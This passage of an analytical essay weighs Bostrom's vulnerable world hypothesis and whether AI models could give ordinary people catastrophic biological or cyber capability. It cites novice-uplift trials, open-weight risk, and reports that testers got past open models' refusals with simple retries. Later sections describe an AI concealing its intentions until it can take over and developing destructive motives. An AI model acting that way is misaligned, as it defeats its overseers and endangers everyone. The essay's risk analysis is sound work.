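His planet of flammable sand illustrates how an entire civilization could overlook such a danger, because fire is almost unknown there until the inhabitants understand chemistry. The sand is magnesium, and each grain has a thin coat of magnesium oxide left over from a time when the air contained a little oxygen. The air is now carbon dioxide, which puts out most fires. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so the sand keeps burning once it catches fire. A little oxygen and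 an intense spark are enough to start the fire.

Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry. A more awkward problem is that lightning or a meteorite might have set the sand on fire long before anyone was there to study it. The example works only if nature never provides the conditions needed to ignite the sand.

### Why it has not already happened by chance

A common argument against easy nukes rests on a similar thought. If a catastrophe were that easy to cause, it would already have happened by accident, and nobody would be here to discuss it. People have made this argument about ice-nine, a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. The oceans have had billions of years to form ice-nine and have not, so it is presumably impossible.

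Nielsen thinks this is reasonable in some respects but fails against someone who is looking for the catastrophe. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion have produced only a tiny fraction of them. Similarly, a person who understood how a lock with forty ten-digit dials worked might open it in an afternoon, while a machine that had tried a billion random combinations every second since the Earth formed would have had less than one chance in 70 trillion of opening it.

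The atomic bomb supports Nielsen's argument. The Earth has contained uranium for four and a half billion years, and natural chain reactions ran for long periods in ore deposits at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago. Yet as far as anyone knows, no nuclear explosion happened on Earth until July 1945, less than seven years after scientists discovered fission.

Bostrom uses past survival more cautiously, in a note about his "worse global warming" scenario. In the Cambrian period the air contained about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly ten times as much as today. If the climate were as sensitive as the scenario requires, human civilization could probably never have arisen. But he adds that this reasoning does not cover substances that barely occur in nature. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, are also potent greenhouse gases, and the Earth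 had never been exposed to large amounts of them before people made them. Past survival is good evidence against dangers that have already occurred naturally on a large scale, but it provides little evidence about a device that somebody has to design and assemble.

The argument is stronger when it is about people instead of nature. Weapons laboratories in several countries have studied nuclear explosions for more than eighty years and had good reason to want a cheaper bomb, but as far as anyone knows they still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. This is decent evidence against an easy nuclear bomb. The argument is weaker for biology, where scientists have been able to edit genes deliberately for only about fifty years and the tools are still improving quickly.

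### The friendly world hypothesis

Nielsen's friendly world hypothesis is that technology is very unlikely ever to make the end of civilization near-inevitable. He believed this for most of his life without putting it into words, and he thinks most people who work on advanced technology still believe it. This "incumbent" position, as he calls it, made sense when even medium-sized destruction was very difficult, but he thinks the science of the last hundred years ought to have made people doubt it. In his experience, some people instinctively think recipes for ruin are possible, some instinctively think they are not, and others refuse to discuss the question. When people refuse, the friendly world hypothesis remains the default without anyone having to defend it.

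A reasonable defense comes partly from Nielsen. Anyone can start a fire, and fires used to destroy whole cities. They rarely do now, because of better materials, fire services and building codes. According to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. Similarly, whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can fight it. Nielsen at first thought that the laws of physics and a civilization's general level of technology determined whether recipes for ruin exist. He now thinks their existence also depends on the surrounding technologies and institutions. A world could therefore be friendly even if people kept making dangerous discoveries, as long as they could also protect themselves in time.

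Nielsen says the best sceptical reply is roughly that dangers usually appear first as smaller problems and people respond, as they did with the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He answers that this works only if dangers grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and that some defenses are much harder to build than the weapons they protect against. Easy nukes is an extreme example, because the first problem to appear would be the loss of a city.

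Neither hypothesis can be tested in the ordinary way. An inventor could refute the friendly world hypothesis by building a cheap device that destroys civilization, but Nielsen points out that even this wouldn't show that destruction had been near-inevitable. No number of safe years could refute the vulnerable world hypothesis, because it concerns every technology that people might ever develop.

The record of safe inventions does little to settle what future inventions will bring. Suppose people have drawn 10,000 balls from Bostrom's urn and none was black. An observer who began by treating every possible share of black balls as equally likely should now think there is about a 50 per cent chance of at least one black ball in the next 10,000 draws. A second observer, who began by thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that the urn held no black balls but otherwise agreed with the first, should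 put the chance of drawing one in the next 10,000 at about 1 in 20,000. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and their estimates differ because of what they believed before the first draw.

Nielsen suspects that people's starting beliefs about whether a recipe for ruin exists come largely from their training. Physicists, chemists and biologists have seen simple rules produce shocking results, such as fire and nuclear chain reactions, so a recipe like that seems plausible to them. An economist may have no such intuition. Nielsen admits that this is unsatisfactory.

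The best evidence for recipes for ruin would be a working example, which nobody should want to produce. Nielsen says he is tempted to find one, and compares the temptation to what the physicist Freeman Dyson called "the glitter of nuclear weapons", but he thinks scientists ought to resist it. This is sensible, but it means that believers have to persuade sceptics without the best evidence. Sceptics can fairly reply that nature's general power to surprise us is weak support for a claim about one particular kind of surprise.

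By 2026 Nielsen preferred to treat the world's vulnerability as a matter of degree. He writes in *Which Future?* that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks that in 2026 bioengineering has made world-changing destruction plausibly available to smaller actors at much lower cost. This is a rough version of the trend Hanson wanted to see, except that Hanson asked about damage people had done and Nielsen describes what they could do. Few people would dispute the claims about 1900 and 1960. The claim about 2026 matters most for Bostrom's argument, but Nielsen has no record of attacks to support it.

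### Whether invention is a draw from an urn

In the urn metaphor, inventors reach in blindly and take whatever comes out. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, accepts this for a thought experiment but distrusts it as a model of the real world. New technologies come from a long process of developing, testing and improving, and engineers can usually explain each step in terms of existing technologies. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about steering research to the pessimism of a driver whose car has broken down. The driver has no idea which of the car's tens of thousands of parts has failed, but a good mechanic knows roughly how they fit together and where to look. Ćirković also objects to Bostrom's claim that humanity has "just been lucky", because luck is notoriously hard to prove.

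Bostrom had already given up part of the metaphor. To allow for slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective research, he supposes that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their color before anyone pulls them out. He also imagines some balls joined by strings or elastic bands, so that one invention drags others along with it. The urn is long and narrow, because some technologies must come before others. A crowd of "scuffling prospectors" reaches into it for gold, glory and citations, rather than a single hand exploring it carefully.

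Ćirković mentions this passage only as a "mild deviation" from the urn, but it concedes his main point that invention has a structure. Adding texture to the balls would let people avoid some black ones, but the strings mean that a harmless-looking discovery could bring a dangerous one with it, and one careful person makes little difference in a crowd.

Recent events provide some support for Ćirković. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, and some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them. As Nielsen recounts, many of the scientists who had been working towards mirror life identified it as a possible black ball before anyone had created it, explained the danger in *Science*, and publicly abandoned the work.

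Nuclear energy is a less encouraging case for forecasting. Rutherford knew more about the nucleus than almost anyone, yet he dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from it the day before Szilard's walk. Ćirković answers doubts about forecasting with a list of experts who wrongly declared things impossible, including Orville Wright, who said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. But the list also weakens Ćirković's own case, because if a pioneer of flight could not foresee what aircraft would do within his lifetime, a map of future technologies could easily leave out the one that matters.

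Ćirković's criticism is about how much warning people could get. Whether an easy weapon is physically possible is a separate question, and we can't answer it with a better description of how inventors work.

### The fragile world

Civilization might collapse even if the urn contains no black balls. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim replaces the urn with an unknown landscape, where a robot representing civilization searches for rewards. It can either explore further or stay where it has already found some. A black ball corresponds to a trap that destroys the robot, but the robot could also dig too deep and make the ground collapse on it. Manheim proposes this as a fifth kind of vulnerability, in which white and gray balls accumulate until the whole system becomes fragile. He hypothesizes that if technology develops indefinitely, the chance of a shock large enough to cause complete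 collapse approaches certainty.

His simplest model is a system that needs all of its *N* parts to work. If part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ)

where *n* = *N*. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a system with ten parts has about a 10 per cent chance of failing, and a system with a hundred parts has a 63 per cent chance. This is the same arithmetic as for a weapon that needs only one successful attacker, with broken parts in place of murderers.

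A farm once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from the neighbors if something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellites, specialized computer chips and distant servers, and a fault in any of them could affect thousands of farms at once. This kind of dependence is often hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

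Manheim thinks companies will spend too little on preventing failures, because a company can lose no more than its own business and so has no financial reason to protect everyone else from the consequences. Moderate precautions may even make things worse, because when breakdowns are less frequent, systems have longer to grow complicated before a failure reveals the problem.

Manheim says the hypothesis fails if certain assumptions are false. At least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, must keep becoming more efficient at the cost of resilience. Resources must not become so abundant that everyone can have plenty of backups, and weaknesses must stay hard to find. For a worldwide collapse, people must also be unable to return to simpler technology, and failures must spread from one system to another or share a common cause. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are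 quite robust because engineers designed them to be, which suggests that people can avoid fragility when they try hard enough.

His examples are also a long way from collapse. The pigment shortage inconvenienced people who wanted a shiny car. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted supply chains in nearly every country, but world GDP fell by only about 3 per cent in 2020 and recovered the next year. Bostrom's threshold is a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), which Sandberg co-wrote, has since examined such risks, but the step from costly disruption to the end of civilization remains the weakest part of the case.

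If Manheim is right, the apocalyptic residual could be empty and civilization would still be in danger. Preventive policing would not help, since nobody would be committing a crime. But his hypothesis and Bostrom's could both be true, and fragility would make easy nukes worse. If each city could feed and supply itself, attackers might have to destroy hundreds of cities to ruin civilization. They would need far fewer bombs if most of the world depended on a few ports, factories and data centers.

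## The case that AI could bring about the easy-nukes situation

Bostrom wrote little about AI as a weapon in 2019, and he never classed it as a Type-1 vulnerability. In a note, he suggests a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as a possible real example of a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival who will take bigger risks. Ambition and fear of the rival are enough to drive this race, so nobody in it has to belong to the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom also lists AI, along with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones, among the technologies that might one day give a state an advantage in striking first. Otherwise he treats AI mostly as a surveillance tool that could monitor camera feeds for anyone preparing an attack.

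One of his examples comes close to easy nukes. He imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a paper, and a blogger seeking page views then posting a clever way for anybody to use the result for mass destruction. Most people could not turn the paper into instructions themselves, but an AI model might do it privately for anyone who asked, and there would be no blog post to alert the authorities.

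Other writers have connected AI with easy nukes more directly. Some argue that AI will give destructive people the skill they lack. Some compare models that anyone can download to the glass and batteries in Bostrom's story. Others think a powerful enough AI system would itself be the easy nuke.

### AI as a source of skill

Dario Amodei gives the fullest statement of the argument about skill in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in how people see AI, although chief executives rarely warn that products like theirs could help somebody kill millions of people. He has in mind AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks and runs as millions of copies. In this part of the essay, he assumes that the AI does what its users want, so anyone can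 in effect rent a genius.

Amodei begins with Joy's point that mass destruction requires both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can shoot people at a school but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. The exceptions he names are Kaczynski, Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins, the biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks. But none of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this was because even they could not make or obtain one.

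A capable AI model would break the correlation by raising the loner to the virologist's level of ability. Amodei worries less about a model reciting facts than about it giving interactive help. He compares this help to technical support, with the model guiding an average person through a long process over weeks or months and fixing problems as they arose. He writes that if enough malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

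Bostrom's argument doesn't include this correlation, which can make a large difference. Suppose that 180,000 specialists could release a plague, but only one in ten million of them would, because they have so much to lose. The expected number of dangerous specialists is 0.018. Now suppose that AI gives the same ability to ten million ordinary people, of whom one in a million would use it. The expected number of dangerous people rises to about 10. The number of capable people grows 57-fold, but the number of dangerous ones grows about 560-fold, because the ordinary people are ten times as likely to have the motive. Both shares may be too high for a plague, but lowering them by the same factor wouldn't change the 560-fold increase.

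In Amodei's argument, AI increases the number of empowered actors and each one's chance of success, even if no more people want mass destruction than before. AI could also increase the harm per attempt, since it might help a trained biologist do something worse than was possible before. His most extreme example is mirror life. He thinks a model far more capable than those of early 2026 might discover how to create it. He worries more about biology than about cyberattacks because a biological attack could kill many more people and is harder to defend against.

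Amodei's conclusion is still weaker than Bostrom's hypothesis. He sees a serious risk of a major attack within a few years of the means becoming widely available, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". An attack that killed five million people would be by far the worst act of terrorism in history, but it would take 240 such attacks to reach the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation.

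In 2023 skeptics said that everything a model could tell an attacker was already on Google. He replies that certain key steps and much of the practical know-how never were. Skeptics then said that models could explain theory but could not help anyone acquire a weapon. He answers that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. By early 2026 he thought they were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a technical degree in another subject through the whole process.

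A multiple like this means little without the starting point. Tripling an untrained person's chance of making a weapon from one in 10,000 raises it to only three in 10,000, but tripling it from one in ten would be catastrophic. Amodei does not give the starting point, and he has good reason not to publish much detail.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people with the motive may not use the opportunity. A biological weapon could infect the attacker, it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it is hard to aim at a particular enemy. It might also take months of work, and most disturbed people aren't that patient. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and a rare one has to appear only once. He adds that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. This is true, but the hijackers belonged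 to an organization with money and training, so they are a poor example of the disturbed loner with whom his argument began. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible.

### Trials with novices

Experiments can partly answer whether AI gives novices the skill. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, points out that it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Two studies published in February 2026 tested what novices could do, with very different results.

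Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of the time along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the participants worked with a virus not known to cause disease.

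Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the central sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the other group, but even this fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further before failing, and had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

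This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. If AI had doubled the completion rate, so that about ten people finished instead of five, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not. Five people also finished with only the internet, though nobody taught them laboratory skills beyond safety, so a lack of training is not an absolute barrier for someone with a well-stocked laboratory and eight weeks.

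Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when all the work was on a screen. None of their 57 participants had much experience of complex biology experiments, though 47 had technical backgrounds; the other ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. They worked on hard problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the same tests without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

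The difference may be because AI helps people much more with knowledge than with hands-on skill, which biologists call "tacit knowledge", or because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The AI group should therefore do noticeably better in a new trial with current models if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but not if the problem was a lack of hands-on skill.

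*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on the clumsiness of novices, because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. This is the judgment of working biologists, not an experimental result, but the five internet-only participants who finished provide some support for it.

Even a perfect trial with volunteers would measure only one of the numbers in the residual argument, and it couldn't show how many people would attempt an attack. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines the gap between biosecurity tests of AI and estimates of real-world risk. A simple calculation shows one reason for the gap. Suppose that without AI there is a 10 per cent chance of at least one successful attack over some period. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to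 succeed and changes nothing else, the chance rises to about 14 per cent. If ten times as many people also make an attempt, because AI makes it look feasible, the chance rises to about 77 per cent.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which people had used Claude for biological research that the company found concerning. The users were scientists rather than disturbed loners, as Gounder recounts in *Anthropic report* (2026). Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a scientist with an unusual project may be easier to spot than a novice with vague questions. But the cases are a reminder that AI can also help people who already have most of the necessary skill, and a little help may be all they need.

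### Open weights as household materials

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can't do any of this once it has released the model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model, run it in private and retrain it to answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse. Once thousands of people have copies, nobody can collect them all, just as the government in Bostrom's story could not collect all the glass.

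Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made the best-known comparison with nuclear weapons. Soon after he left Google in 2023, Tech Monitor reported his view that people are more likely to exploit AI if its code is freely available online. In February 2024 he called for a ban on open-source models. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that he told a conference in Toronto that releasing big models is like "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops.

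Hinton's comparison goes further than Bostrom's story, because Hinton's customer buys a finished bomb, while Bostrom's Szilard discovers that a shop's ordinary goods can be made into one. An open-weight model that can advise on weapons is more like Szilard's discovery than like the bomb or the glass used to make it. The model costs almost nothing to copy and nobody can take it back, but an attacker still needs the physical materials.

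The comparison with glass works better for how widespread a model could become before anyone knew it was dangerous. Glass and batteries were already in every home when Szilard took his walk. A developer might test a model, find nothing alarming and release it, and a year later somebody might find a way to train or prompt it that brings out a dangerous ability. The models in the study by Zhang and colleagues could do more than the novices managed to get out of them, so some abilities could plausibly go unnoticed until after release.

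Open weights mainly change the number of empowered actors. They give access to people whom a company would have turned away, and they stop the number from falling later. They do not make a pathogen deadlier or a novice more skillful than the same model would by answering the same questions on a company's computers.

Estimates of how many people this might kill are largely guesswork. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post from mid-2025, estimates an average of around 100,000 deaths a year once open models can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the post says killed about 30 million people. It estimates that open models would add "somewhat more than 0.1%" to the chance of such a pandemic each year. An added chance of exactly 0.1 per cent would give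 an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either a chance of about 0.33 per cent or some pandemics much worse than Covid-19.

The estimate also depends on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are. This number is unknown, which is also a problem for Bostrom's argument. The author also worries that a few early attacks with heavy media coverage could inspire others, as mass shootings do in the United States.

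Even at 0.33 per cent a year, the chance of such a pandemic in a century would be only 28 per cent, and the pandemic would kill about a fortieth of the number in Bostrom's definition. So a person could accept this estimate, expect open models to kill a great many people, and still deny that the models are a black ball.

The author does not want people to campaign against releasing these models, even if they worry about AI takeover. Open weights let outside researchers study how to make AI safe, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, so a small reduction in that risk could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year. The author's view would change for models that could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

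The blogger Scott Alexander also declines to campaign against open weights, but for a different reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he argues that small disasters will come before large ones. AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and somebody's anthrax letters will kill two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban everything. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack before a large one becomes possible.

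A ban after the first attack would prevent new releases, but people would still have the models they already had, just as they would still have household materials. Alexander's argument therefore works only if the models in circulation by then are good enough for a small attack but not for a large one.

### The AI system as the weapon

Alexander had strongly opposed open AI a decade earlier because he feared the AI itself. His Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published four years before Bostrom's article, tells a story very similar to easy nukes. In 1920, some members of the elite worry that one country will get the atomic bomb first and rule the world. They pay physicists to develop a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine. But if the builder makes a mistake, the bomb explodes and destroys the entire hemisphere. Pleased that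 nobody can now monopolize the bomb, the elites send instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

The story was a response to the founding of OpenAI, which at first planned to make its AI available to everyone. An interviewer had asked its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this might empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AI systems would work to stop the occasional bad actor, much as the good majority of people restrain the bad minority now. Alexander thought this missed the danger. If anybody could control the first superintelligent AI, even a villain, he thought that would be better than we have any right to expect. He was more afraid of "Dr. Amoral", who wants to finish first and doesn't check whether the system will stay under control. If the designs are public, the most careless person in the world determines how fast the AI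 gets built.

This story is closer to Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability, which he calls the limiting case of Type-1, because it requires no ill-intentioned people. It does not meet his definition of Type-1 itself, since nobody in it wants to destroy anything. If Dr. Amoral hurries because rivals are close behind, the story becomes the Type-2a race. The apocalyptic residual matters only if somebody deliberately tells a powerful AI system to attack humanity.

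In that case, AI mainly increases the harm each attempt could do. Someone who could otherwise have destroyed one city might now be able to end civilization, so one successful attempt would be enough, as with bio-doom.

Better methods of controlling AI would reduce the danger from careless builders like Dr. Amoral, whose systems do not do what they want. But if everyone had access to the same obedient systems, these methods would increase the danger from malicious users, who are dangerous because the AI does what they want. Alexander's argument also requires that AI improve very suddenly, so that there is no time to test a weak system before a strong one arrives. He accepted in 2015 that openness had real advantages if progress was slow and control was easy.

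He has since given up one of his assumptions. In 2015 he and other critics of openness thought that advanced AI would consist of clever algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with a copy could then become a leading laboratory. They did not yet know how much would depend on computing power and training. According to Astral Codex Ten now, people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it. Very few organizations can therefore build the equivalent of the Model T bomb, but millions of people could give orders to a system that somebody else had built and released.

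An AI system might also act without orders. Torres counts superintelligent machines among those who might press a doomsday button, and Amodei's argument about them closely resembles Bostrom's argument about people. Amodei says that training produces many strange and unintended behaviors, some of which will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or because it has concluded that it is playing a video game in which the goal is to defeat everyone else. He says that nobody needs to know in advance what motive a model would have, much as Bostrom doesn't need to know which grievance will motivate a bomber. Amodei thinks the risk is real, but he rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable or even probable.

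The law of large numbers applies less readily to copies of an AI model than to people. Amodei imagines AI as a country of 50 million geniuses. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, 50 million unrelated people would include about 50 members of the residual. Fifty million copies of one model share the same training, so a destructive tendency would probably exist in nearly all of them or in none, although copies can behave differently in different circumstances. This could make a disaster much less likely than with 50 million separate people. But if the tendency did exist, there would be millions of attackers instead of 50, and they could work together.

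A small attack might not come before an AI takeover, either. Alexander expects human terrorists to fail publicly long before they kill millions, but he thinks a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. So he would prepare for an AI takeover in advance, but would wait for the first attack before asking governments to act against criminals with open models.

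## The case that AI differs from easy nukes

In Bostrom's story, anyone can get the ingredients, nobody can take the method back, one person can do all the work, and no defense exists. AI in late 2026 clearly shares only one of these features: nobody can take a model back once its developer has published the weights. People who reject the comparison mostly rely on these differences, though some of the differences are shrinking.

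The main text for this case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will arrive over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. A new AI method may appear suddenly, but companies then have to build products with it, and people have to change how they work. In August 2024, for example, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

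Much of what slows a hospital's use of AI doesn't slow a murderer, who needs no regulator's approval and has no staff to retrain. But he still faces what Narayanan and Kapoor call the "capability-reliability gap", which means that AI systems able to do a task often can't do it dependably. If a project has 20 steps and an AI model's guidance is right nine times in ten at each, the whole project goes right only 12 per cent of the time. How much protection this gives depends on how much a mistake sets him back. A hacker whose program fails can try again in a minute, but a failed step in a laboratory can waste a week.

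### Companies as a control point

Developers can choose who uses the strongest AI models because the models run on the developers' computers, whereas nobody needs permission to use the glass and batteries in the easy-nukes thought experiment. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to trusted defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) from start to finish on its own. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before they can use the models that are best at this.

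Such control is well suited to the kind of attack Amodei expects, in which the attacker uses AI as technical support over weeks or months. Suppose the attacker needs 50 sessions and the company has a 5 per cent chance of spotting him in each. If these chances are independent, he has about an 8 per cent chance of getting through all 50. They probably aren't independent, because a cover story that works once will usually work again, so his chances are better than 8 per cent. But unlike the bomber in Bostrom's story, he still depends on a company that can cut him off.

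Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless think that the model is the wrong place for the main defense, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. In their example of phishing, a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. The criminal might ask a model to collect public information about the employee and then write a persuasive message. A marketing department could make the same requests. Only the criminal's own software connects the steps, and the model has no access to that software. They say that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build "a computer that cannot be used for bad things", and that the result will be either too restrictive for honest users or ineffective against determined attackers.

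Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defenses "downstream" of the model, at the points where an attack has to succeed. Against phishing, these defenses are email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, secure operating systems and staff training, all developed to stop human criminals. Against biological weapons, the defenses belong where attackers buy materials and where suppliers screen orders. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose training models to refuse, and they think it deters casual attackers.

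Limits on AI can also weaken defenders. A model blocked from looking for software flaws can't help a programmer find and fix them, while a motivated attacker can train their own model. For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor's overall approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, roughly society's ability to absorb attacks and recover from them, which they put ahead of limiting who has AI.

Phishing suits their argument unusually well because each step is innocent by itself. Some questions about dangerous pathogens have few innocent uses, so a company can refuse to answer them with little harm to its customers. A company can also review everything an account has asked for over several weeks, which gives it much more context than a model has when answering one request. Company safeguards may therefore work best against biological weapons, which is also where a failure would do the most harm.

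### When the weights are public

Companies lose nearly all of this control when they publish a model's weights. The model may still refuse some requests, but refusals are a weak barrier. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

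GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated the same model's safeguards as mixed and found that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

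Z.ai took more care with the next version. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. During that time it tested the safeguards and gave selected security partners access, and then it released the weights. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but SaferAI's result for the earlier model is consistent with Anthropic's findings.

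An open model isn't quite a household object, either. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people would have to rent computing power to run it. Renting is a weaker control point than the developer's own servers, and it may not last. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year or less, according to its page *Open-weight models*.

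### How far open models lag

The best open models are weaker than the best closed ones, so people who use open models to avoid company safeguards are limited to abilities that closed models reached earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

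The figure of 93 days includes the month since Kimi's weights came out. On release day, the model was 64 days behind. The shorter figure matters more to defenders against misuse, because their time to prepare ended when the weights came out. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The true lag would then be longer, but the extra time would help only defenders who could use those models.

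The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was smaller on short tasks that test one skill and larger on simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

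The estimated lag between open and closed models varies considerably with the choice of test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly eight to ten months where the questions were private, but only four to six where they were public, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. If so, an open model that looks three months behind may be further behind in practical use. There is less evidence for biology, though SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks.

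### Advice, materials and damage

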